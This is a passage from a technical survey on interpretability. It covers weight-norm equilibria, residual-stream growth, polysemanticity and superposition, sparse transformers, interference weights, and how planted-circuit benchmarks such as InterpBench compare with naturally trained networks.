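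$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2\approx(1-\eta\lambda)^2\|w_t\|^2+\eta^2C,\qquad \|w\|_{\text{balance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\eta C}{2\lambda}}.$$

The typical size of a single weight at this point is $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$, which depends only on the optimiser's settings. The balance therefore fixes the average eigenvalue of the weight spectrum at about $\eta/2\lambda$, but the shape of the spectrum can still reflect what the network has learned.

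Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, tracked weight norms throughout the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. They used AdamW with $\lambda=0.1$ and a peak learning rate of 0.00045, for which the formula gives a typical weight of 0.047. The weights started at about 0.02. The norms of the query and key matrices grew for the first 120 to 180 billion of the run's 400 billion tokens and then stopped, which Donaghy and colleagues attribute to weight decay. The weights still rotate at the balance point. The formula from Kosson and colleagues predicts a rotation of about an eighth of a degree per step at the peak learning rate.

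By the end of the run, the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak, which lowered the balance point to 0.015. The weights had too little time to reach it, because at that learning rate the squared norm takes about 77,000 steps to get halfway to its balance value, and the whole run had 80,957. A matrix's final norm therefore also depends on the learning-rate schedule. The value matrices, whose scale does affect the output, grew throughout the run, most of all in the later layers.

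Noise alone can reproduce some of these curves. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) simulated AdamW with random numbers in place of gradients, using the same learning rates and weight decay as a real training run. The simulated norm of the matrix that produces the output scores matched the real norm under strong weight decay and came close under weak weight decay. The two differed when the settings made the real norm very small and the model had no other way to scale its outputs.

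Velikanov and colleagues consider the balance norm a harmful by-product of training. When they added trainable scale factors to the rows and columns of each matrix, the average score on seven tests rose from 30.8% to 32.0% with Adam and from 31.9% to 33.0% with Muon. Without these factors, the rows of a matrix had very similar norms. A planted-circuit model could therefore match a natural model's weight norms just by using the same optimiser settings.

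### Why correct answers still push the logits up

The cross-entropy loss can also make norms grow. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the right answer, computed from the classifier's output scores, called logits. With two possible answers and a gap of $m$ between the right and wrong logits, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.127 for a gap of 2, 0.018 for a gap of 4 and 0.0003 for a gap of 8. Once every training answer is right, scaling up all the logits always lowers the loss without changing any answer.

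*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that when some set of weights lets a linear classifier label every example correctly, the weight norm grows without limit, as $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. The direction of the weights settles on the one that leaves the widest margin around the boundary. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, $\log t$ only doubles, whereas $\sqrt t$ increases about 32-fold.

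Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found the same pressure in small networks trained on addition modulo 113. After these networks had fitted all their training examples, the gradient pointed largely in a direction that only scales up the logits. Without weight decay, the logits grew until the softmax failed numerically. Once the right logit is about 17 above the others, 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the other terms in the softmax sum, so the loss becomes exactly zero and the right answer's logit no longer receives a gradient. Learning then stopped, in some cases before test accuracy had improved at all. Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly let the networks generalise without weight decay, even though their weight norms increased substantially.

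Ordinary language modelling is less subject to this pressure. The same words can have different continuations, so no model can predict every next token with certainty, and the best scale for the logits is finite. In Donaghy and colleagues' run, the norm of the output matrix peaked near 100 billion tokens and then declined. They had also added a small penalty to limit the logits' scale, so the run doesn't show what cross-entropy would have done alone. The pressure is strongest on tasks that a network can solve perfectly, including most of the small algorithmic tasks in planted-circuit benchmarks, and it leaves very small gradients for any method that relies on them.

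### Growth from layer to layer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of texts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and measured the norm of the residual stream after each layer. Between layers 5 and 41 the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of $1.045^{36}\approx4.9$. They left out the first token, where massive activations produce a different curve.

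The growth rate varies between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth of 11.1% per layer in GPT-2 small (4.3-fold in total over the layers analysed), 7.7% in Gemma-2-2B (1.5-fold) and 32.6% in Qwen3-8B-Base (4.4-fold). The Qwen rate can't hold throughout the model's 36 layers, because at 32.6% per layer a 4.4-fold increase takes only about five layers. Heimersheim and Turner also found models from the research group EleutherAI whose norm fell in the later layers.

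Some of the growth in activation norms comes from adding vectors together. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers layers that each add an independent vector of length 1 to the residual stream. After $L$ layers the expected squared norm is $L$, so the norm is about $\sqrt L$, or 6.9 after 48 layers. The next layer must then write a vector of about that length to have a comparable effect. If every layer writes a vector whose length is a fixed fraction of the current norm, the norm grows exponentially. A vector at right angles to the stream must be 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, while a vector pointing the same way needs to be only 4.5% as long. Heimersheim and Turner found that the layer outputs in GPT-2 XL were too small to explain the growth unless they pointed partly along the stream.

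Their preferred explanation is that deleting information is hard, because each layer reads a normalised copy of the stream and has no direct access to the length of the vector it would need to subtract. A layer can instead drown out old information by writing new information at a slightly larger scale. Some of the growth is stored in the weights, since the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 gave steadily larger outputs even for random inputs of constant size. The norms of the individual MLP matrices did not grow at that rate, but the share of active neurons rose through part of the network. A layer-by-layer plot of weight norms would therefore have missed much of the effect.

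In *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), a language model's layers all started with the same weight norm, but during training the norms developed a clear upward trend with depth. Even so, the later layers' outputs may not grow as fast as the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that each layer's contribution relative to the stream's norm drops sharply near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and stays low until the last few layers.

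### Effects on steering and ablation

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that the same vector barely moves a stream with a large norm but can substantially rotate one with a small norm. For example, a vector of norm 10 at right angles to a stream of norm 20 turns it by 27 degrees. If the stream's norm has grown 4.9-fold, to 98, the vector turns it by only 6 degrees. The next layer normalises its input and responds mainly to the direction, so the steering effect is several times smaller. An experiment that adds the same vector at each layer in turn may therefore find that early layers work best only because the stream's norm is smallest there. Setting the vector's length to a fixed fraction of the local norm removes this confound. Patching an activation from one layer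 into another has the same problem.

In a network with layer normalisation, ablating one component rescales the contributions of all the others. Suppose one component contributes a vector of norm 60 and the rest of the residual stream, at right angles to it, has norm 80, so the total norm is 100. If an experimenter sets the component to zero, the next normalisation divides by a number proportional to 80 instead of 100, and every remaining contribution becomes 25% larger. Part of the measured effect then comes from this rescaling. A Tracr model has no layer normalisation, so removing one variable does not rescale the others, and testing an ablation method only on such models would not reveal this side effect.

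### Architectures that limit the growth

Many current architectures limit residual growth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes one group of methods that shrink what each block takes from or adds to the residual stream. One multiplies each block's normalised input by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$, where $\ell$ is the layer number, so layer 24 receives its input at a fifth of the usual scale. Another normalises each block's output before adding it to the stream.

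Other designs change the addition itself. In Attention Residuals, from the developers of the Kimi models, each layer's input is a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs (*Depth Memory*, 2026). The softmax weights add up to 1, so the average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) keeps ordinary addition inside each block of layers but normalises the stream between blocks, which resets its scale. The norm-agnostic architecture stores the norm in a separate stream so that a layer's contribution doesn't depend on it. A flat norm curve therefore doesn't show that a model is untrained.

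### Scales that someone chose

Compiled and hand-written networks aren't trained, so their norms don't grow during training. In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, the residual stream goes from three non-zero entries to at most five across layers, so its norm rises from $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ to at most $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, or at most about 29%. Each variable has its own dimensions, so later layers don't need larger outputs to outweigh earlier ones.

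The factor of 100 in Tracr's attention scores is a safety margin. Changing it to 200 would double the norm of $W_{QK}$ and scale the start marker's share of attention by $e^{-100}$ instead of $e^{-50}$, with no practical effect on the output. The large weights in GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network also act as switches.

Training can produce similarly hard switches. Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights of their small language models by 1,000, and the direction of the representations hardly changed (cosine similarity 1.00). Most attention heads in the models trained on newspaper text either attended to about one position or spread their attention evenly over all the available ones. Tracr builds its selectors from the same two patterns, so sharp attention is not unique to compiled networks. Scaling the weights changed the direction of the representations more in larger pretrained models,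 with a final-layer similarity of 0.65 for RoBERTa and at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet.

Some weight and activation norms can change without changing the function a network computes. Multiplying a head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 leaves every attention score unchanged. If every layer normalises its input, multiplying the embeddings and everything the layers write by the same number changes the residual stream's norm at every layer but not the output. Velikanov and colleagues saw both scales drift during training when they did not apply weight decay to the scale factors. Neither change affects the ratio between the stream's norms at two layers, so the growth rate is a better statistic to compare across models than the norm itself.

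## Why do trained neurons respond to unrelated things?

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two polysemantic neurons in the image classifier ResNet50, one responding strongly to lipstick and wild boars and the other to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. A neuron that responds to both the front and the side of a car is not polysemantic, because its triggers are related. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction, and uses an older word, "multifaceted", for neurons that respond to many kinds of input.

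Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret because you can't tell just from seeing that such a neuron is active which of its triggers is present.

### Polysemanticity without superposition, and the reverse

Researchers often explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, and some use the two words interchangeably. Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, while superposition is a claim about the directions in which a network represents features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count a set of features as being in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder can still recover every feature's value to within a stated error.

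A rotation produces polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two features have values $f_1$ and $f_2$, and each has its own neuron. Rotating the two directions by 45° changes the activations to

$$\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both neurons now respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, though, and rotating them back recovers both values exactly.

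Conversely, each neuron can respond to a single feature even when the residual stream that feeds it is in superposition. For example, a two-dimensional stream can hold three features whose directions are 120° apart. These directions overlap because at most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. The next MLP has three ReLU neurons, each reading along one of the directions. When only the first feature is present, with value $t > 0$, the neurons receive $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, so only the first is active after the ReLU. By symmetry, each neuron responds only to its own feature.

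### Five features in two dimensions

The standard demonstration of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their model compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad y=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

In the smallest example, $x$ has five entries and $h$ has two, so the columns of $W$ are five directions in a plane. Elhage and colleagues weighted some features more heavily in the loss than others and varied how often the features were absent. When the features were nearly always present, the trained model gave the two most important ones their own directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon.

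In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart, which gives dot products of 0.31 and −0.81. If one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four are unwanted and are called interference. ReLU removes the negative ones. Making the directions about 20% longer and setting the bias to −0.45 removes the positive ones too, so the output is exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0.

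This correction fails when two features are present at once. If they are neighbours, each reads 1.45 instead of 1. If they are not, both read 0, and the absent feature between them reads 0.45.

How much this costs depends on how often it happens. Suppose that every feature is simply on (1) or off (0), that the features are independent and equally important, and that the model outputs the average value for any feature it does not store. The expected squared error of the three arrangements is then:

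| How often each feature is on | Two features stored at right angles | Four features in opposite pairs | Five features in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0013 |

The best arrangement changes in the order that Elhage and colleagues observed. Dropping a feature causes an error almost every time the feature is on, so the average error is roughly proportional to the feature's frequency $p$. Interference causes an error only when two features are on together, so its average error is roughly proportional to $p^2$, which is much smaller for rare features.

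Larger spaces make the trade even better, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks, but wrote that it was very unclear how far their toy results generalise. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same model, gave all features equal importance and found that some could still go unrepresented even when the network used superposition.

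### Shortage, accident and noise

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is that a network has too few neurons for its features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource divided among features. In its model, as Shi, Li and colleagues describe it, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare large values, is above 3, the value for a bell curve. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% or more than about 79% of the time. Features with kurtosis below 3 each get a whole dimension or none.

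Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity* that polysemantic neurons can also appear when there are enough neurons for every feature. They used a model like the one above, without a bias, and added a penalty on the total size of the activations. The penalty pulls all of a feature's weights towards zero with equal force, while the reconstruction loss pushes up large weights more than small ones. Each feature therefore ends up on a single neuron, usually the one whose random starting weight for that feature was largest.

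Two features can have the same winning neuron by chance. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other. The ReLU at the output then separates them without any error, so training does not push them onto different neurons.

This argument also predicts how many polysemantic neurons there will be. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features share a winner with probability $1/m$, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so about $n^2/4m$ neurons should be polysemantic. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier write-up of the work, reports that this matched experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for a network with 256 neurons and 4 for one with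 4,096, which has 16 neurons for every feature.

The result depends on an unusual training set, in which every example contains exactly one feature. If two features that share a neuron were both present, their contributions of +1 and −1 would cancel and the model would output neither. Training on such examples would push the features onto different neurons, so the formula probably overestimates accidental polysemanticity where features often occur together. Unrelated features rarely occur together, so this matters less for real text or images.

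Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can produce the same kind of polysemanticity as the activation penalty. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that how polysemantic a model becomes also depends on which of several solutions training reaches. They made toy models less polysemantic, without increasing the loss, by steering training towards solutions with moderately negative biases. Adding neurons to each layer also reduced polysemanticity.

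The remedy for polysemanticity depends on its cause. If a layer has too few neurons, adding enough for every feature could solve the problem. But the accidental polysemanticity in Lecomte and colleagues' model would persist until the number of neurons approached the square of the number of features, which is 65,536 for 256 features.

### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for a theme, but this shows only the extremes. A neuron whose top 20 examples are all about chess may respond moderately to many other things, and those moderate activations may account for most of its effect on the network. The method can also make a neuron look polysemantic when it isn't. For example, the top examples for a neuron that responds to columns of numbers might be bank statements, tide tables and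 bus timetables, which seem unrelated if the reader misses the shared format.

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations of one or a few neurons. If the same neuron helps predict several unrelated properties, it is probably polysemantic. A probe can detect only properties the researcher thought to test, and its success shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A low score is also hard to interpret. For example, suppose a single number stores two independent on-off features as $h=f_1-f_2$. According to Shi, Li and colleagues, the best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A probe with a ReLU explains nearly all of it when the features are rare.

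Automated scoring replaces the human reader with a language model, which reads examples, writes a short explanation of the neuron, and is scored on how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activations on other text. Researchers use the same approach for the features of sparse autoencoders. High scores do not guarantee that the network uses the features. Shi, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

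Other measures count how many neurons are highly active for more than one class of text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class in a dataset. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity. Two random sets of that size would share about 30% of their members. But both classes consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responds to words about films would be in both sets without being polysemantic.

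Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, measured a similar confusion between words and meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" in a sentence about lenders and in one about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may just detect the word. Using 407 words with at least two distinct meanings, they compared pairs of sentences in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Some pairs shared the word but not the meaning, and others shared the meaning but not the word.

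In all nine models, inputs that shared a word activated more of the same neurons than inputs that shared a meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. A standard score flagged some GPT-2 neurons as polysemantic, and about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons shared a word form. The dataset contained only words with several meanings, so this percentage is weak evidence about neurons in general. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score, only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons lost the polysemantic label. They consider that a lower bound, because they adjusted the score for only the 50 strongest word detectors per word.

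Ait Hou and Hwa also found a sparse autoencoder feature that an automated system had labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The label is plainly wrong, since the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs and responded to 232 of the test words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". They conclude that the feature encodes word form, but that is also doubtful, because 232 different words have no form in common. Their test only shows that the feature doesn't distinguish between a word's meanings, which would also be true of a feature that responds to something else.

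### Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

If a dense network approximates a larger, sparser one, as Elhage and colleagues hypothesize, training the sparse network directly might keep neurons from responding to unrelated things. Gao and colleagues took this approach in November 2025 with transformers that predict Python code.

After every AdamW update, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The gradients still covered all the weights, so a deleted connection could return if its next update was large enough. Training began with a dense model and reached the target sparsity about halfway through. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network, and this milder constraint may account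 for some of the models' readability.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could reach a fixed loss when they replaced every other node with its average activation. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They measured circuit size as the number of non-zero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

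Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the model did not duplicate the circuit's function. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both.

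The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quote, while another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them.

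Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket. The complete model made this mistake on long lists. This correct prediction is stronger evidence than circuit size alone, because it concerned inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

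Not every node was readable. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Replacing a node with its average value is a fairly weak test, and Gao and colleagues found that a stricter one, which replaces a node with its values on other text, was much harder to pass. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites a replication in which such circuits were small and easy to interpret but could misrepresent what the model computed.

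Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They do not expect sparse training to produce frontier models. They have also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, and have had some early success changing the dense model's behaviour through the sparse model's nodes.

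Even so, these models were trained on ordinary next-token prediction with a standard optimiser, and they are sparser than most of the hand-written networks that Lehmann examined, so a test that counted zeros would misclassify them. Polysemantic neurons and dense weights are therefore signs of training that puts no limit on the number of connections. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove that a model is natural, because some benchmark makers deliberately build them into planted circuits.

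### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. In the pentagon, the matrix $W^{\top}W$ connects the five inputs to the five outputs. The task needs only the five connections that link each feature to itself, which have a weight of 1.45. With the scaling used above, ten of the other 20 connections are 0.45 and ten are −1.17, so unrelated features appear strongly connected in the matrix.

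Turner and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated virtual weights, each of which gives the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another through the residual stream. Some of these connect each of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary to the score of each possible next token. These connections, about 16.8 million in total, all pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so training cannot set each one separately.

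The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the prediction worse. It does little damage because the other paths through the network keep the score of "utions" low.

Turner and colleagues therefore also measured a weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss would rise without it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Size was generally a poor guide to whether a weight was useful. Some of the largest weights, such as those from a feature for Chinese text to parts of Chinese characters, were useful, while others were interference. The most effective weights were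 nearly all helpful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but that still left about 50 million of the original 331 million. Keeping only 1%, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, badly hurt performance. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were at least slightly helpful. Removing interference did not make the network sparse, but Turner and colleagues think a better choice of units might.

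The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the interference. The model also has no layer normalisation, which makes the virtual weights exact. In a normalised model their effects would vary with the input. The example of "IN" and "utions" does not depend on how anyone divides the MLP into features, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

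Tracr's models have no interference weights of this kind, because each variable has its own axis and the virtual weight between two unrelated variables is exactly zero. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, would introduce interference weights wherever two variables share a direction.

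## Which training signatures do planted-circuit models reproduce?

Tracr builds networks without gradient descent, so they lack the signatures that training leaves. Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer from random weights with added loss terms that push it towards a chosen circuit. The resulting network has a known circuit and might also show some training signatures.

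### The three losses

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. One program adds $a$ and $b$ first, then $c$. Another adds $b$ and $c$ first, then $a$. Both always return the right sum, so an ordinary loss cannot distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. If each program runs on (1, 2, 3) with its intermediate sum replaced by the value from a run on (10, 20, 30), the first returns 10 + 20 + 3 = 33 and the second returns 1 + 20 + 30 = 51.

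To plant the first program, the experimenter chooses a component of the transformer, such as one attention head, to hold $a+b$. During training, the experimenter swaps that component's activation in the same way and penalises any answer other than 33. The program is called the high-level model, and the transformer is the low-level model. The alignment lists which components stand for each step of the program.

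Write $M(b; V\leftarrow s)$ for the output of model $M$ on a base input $b$ when part $V$ has the value it takes on a source input $s$. With $H$ for the program, $L$ for the transformer and $y_b$ for the right answer, the three losses are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{behaviour:}\quad & \ell\big(L(b),\,y_b\big)\\ \text{matching:}\quad & \ell\big(L(b;\Pi(V)\leftarrow s),\,H(b;V\leftarrow s)\big)\\ \text{strictness:}\quad & \ell\big(L(b;U\leftarrow s),\,y_b\big)\end{aligned}$$

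where $V$ is a step of the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the set of components aligned with it, and $U$ is a component outside the circuit. The function $\ell$ is cross-entropy when the answer is a category and squared error when it is a number. IIT uses the first two losses, and the strict variant, SIIT, uses all three.

Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss because a network can satisfy the first two losses without confining the computation to the circuit. Their example is a network that should compute $3x+2$ and has three components, one of them in the circuit. Suppose the circuit component outputs $3x+2$, the other two output $x$ and $-x$, and the network adds the three outputs. Every answer is right because $x$ and $-x$ cancel. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping the circuit component gives 14, which matches the program, so the first two losses are zero. But swapping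 only the component that outputs $x$ changes the answer from 5 to 8, and the strictness loss penalises that change.

Swapping one outside component at a time can still miss computation outside the circuit. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that two outside heads might copy the work of a circuit head, with a later MLP ignoring whichever of the three outputs differed from the other two. No single swap would then change the model's output. They therefore swapped each outside component with probability one half, so that two such heads are swapped together in a quarter of the training steps.

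Gupta and colleagues originally updated the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, because a single update on the combined loss worked worse. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found that the single update worked once they lowered Adam's $\beta_2$ from 0.999 to 0.9, which gives older squared gradients less weight. This setting is unusual, and it could affect the statistics of the finished network because the size of trained weights depends heavily on the optimiser.

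### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 transformers. One has a planted circuit for completing sentences with the right name, and the other 85 follow Tracr programs, 26 written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench. The programs' tasks include removing repeated symbols, detecting spam words and checking whether a number is prime. Many of the TracrBench tasks apply a fixed function, such as a cube root, to each symbol separately, so one MLP could solve them as a lookup table. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models that were public in 2024 and judged that some tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation.

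The networks are small. Those based on Tracr programs have up to four attention heads per layer, while the Tracr versions usually have one or two, so the strictness loss has spare heads to act on. The width of the residual stream is the number of heads times the size of each head, and the MLPs are four times as wide as the stream. The name-completion model has six layers, four heads per layer and a residual stream of width 64.

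Gupta and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, usually for one to eight hours on a single GPU. They stopped training the 16 main models when these reached 100% on two measures on held-out data. The first is the share of swaps inside the circuit after which the transformer and the program agree. The second is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. The 69 models added later came close to 100% but did not always reach it. For example, a model that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.62% on the second measure.

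Among the main models, the component outside the planted circuit with the largest effect was in the model for `frac_prevs`, the fraction of x symbols so far. It changed 9% of the outputs, even though that model was trained with a weight of 10 on the strictness loss, compared with 0.4 to 1 for the others. Networks trained without the strictness loss often had components outside the circuit with large effects.

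The known circuit is specified only at the level of whole components. A head aligned with a step of the program may implement that step through where it attends, what it copies, or both. In the name-completion model, each step is aligned with a whole layer, so the layer's four heads can divide the work in any way.

Some circuits are hard to plant. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports applying SIIT to 30 more TracrBench tasks to extend InterpBench, but only eight passed the reconstruction check. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a separately trained version of InterpBench's name-completion model. The two models are the same size, but MIB's took 70 hours to train on a much faster GPU, after a search for good weights for the three losses. Collections of planted circuits may therefore favour circuits that are easy to train into a model with gradient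 descent.

### The evidence for realism

Gupta and colleagues ran two tests of how realistic SIIT networks are. For both, they trained SIIT, IIT and natural networks with the same architecture as the Tracr network for each task. These networks lack the spare heads of the published InterpBench models, so the results apply to close relatives of those models. The natural networks are tiny transformers, each trained on a single task, rather than language models.

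The first test compared weight histograms for `frac_prevs`, using the output matrix of the first MLP. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of weights that fall in bin $i$ of two histograms, their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the histograms are identical. A bin that holds 10% of one network's weights and 0.01% of the other's adds $0.1\times\log 1000\approx0.69$. Tracr's histogram is a spike at zero, so many bins are like this.

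The second test used ACDC, an automatic method that searches for a circuit by removing connections that barely affect the output, as judged by a threshold. The researchers replaced every component that ACDC rejected with its average activation and measured the remaining accuracy. They repeated this at many thresholds to get a curve for each network, then calculated how strongly the curves of different networks correlate.

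| Pair of networks | Divergence of weight histograms (one task) | Correlation of accuracy after pruning (average of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Natural and SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Natural and IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Tracr and SIIT | 9.83 | 0.64 |
| Tracr and IIT | 9.89 | 0.56 |
| SIIT and IIT | 0.04 | 0.79 |

SIIT weights are much closer to natural ones than Tracr weights are, but a divergence of 0.16 is easy to achieve. Two bell curves centred on zero have that divergence when one is about 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the other. If the natural histogram is roughly bell-shaped, a random matrix with about the right spread would match it as well as the SIIT matrix does. Shuffling the entries of the SIIT matrix would destroy the circuit but leave the divergence at 0.16.

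The choice of task also limits the comparison. `frac_prevs` is one of two tasks among the main 16 whose answer is a number, so the networks learned it with squared error. Unlike squared error, cross-entropy keeps pushing the output scores up after every answer is right. The weights of SIIT and natural networks might therefore differ more on the other 14 tasks, especially if one kind of network trained for longer after reaching perfect accuracy.

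The pruning test measures behaviour, which is closer to what benchmark users care about. SIIT networks resembled natural ones more than Tracr networks did in all 11 randomly chosen tasks that Gupta and colleagues plotted. The correlations need a baseline, though, because accuracy usually falls as a search discards more of a network. Two curves can therefore correlate even when the networks have little in common, as the 0.57 for Tracr suggests. Correlation also ignores constant differences in accuracy. If a natural network keeps 90%, 70% and 30% accuracy at three thresholds and another keeps 60%, 40% and 0%, the correlation is exactly 1. Comparing two natural networks trained from different random starts would show how high a correlation to expect.

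IIT networks did slightly better than SIIT networks on both tests, although they are worse at confining the computation to the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this is because IIT leaves more of the network unconstrained, but they consider the differences too small to support firm claims. If the differences are real, confining the computation more fully to the planted circuit would make the network less natural.

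Neither test measures activations directly, so the claim in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* that InterpBench activations are close to natural ones rests on the indirect evidence from pruning. Gupta and colleagues do give activation norms for a few components, including an average output norm of 1.51 for one head outside the circuit of the `frac_prevs` model. No entry of a vector can be larger than the vector's norm, so this head does not typically write massive activations, but the figure does not cover the rest of the residual stream.

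### Several circuits in one MLP

Gupta and colleagues did not use the InterpBench models to study superposition because each model performs one task and so has too few features to require it. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fix this by training several circuits into the same transformer.

The planted circuits perform four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive repeats, and removing any symbol that has appeared before. In the combined models, several circuits share the same MLPs, but each circuit has its own attention heads. The first token of every input identifies the task, and a spare head reads that token.

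Combining tasks complicates the interchange interventions. Swapping the task token can give the bracket task a string of letters, which aren't in its vocabulary, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such symbols with random brackets. They also had to choose the bracket strings carefully because almost every random string is unbalanced. With random strings, a network could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced", and few swaps would change the right answer.

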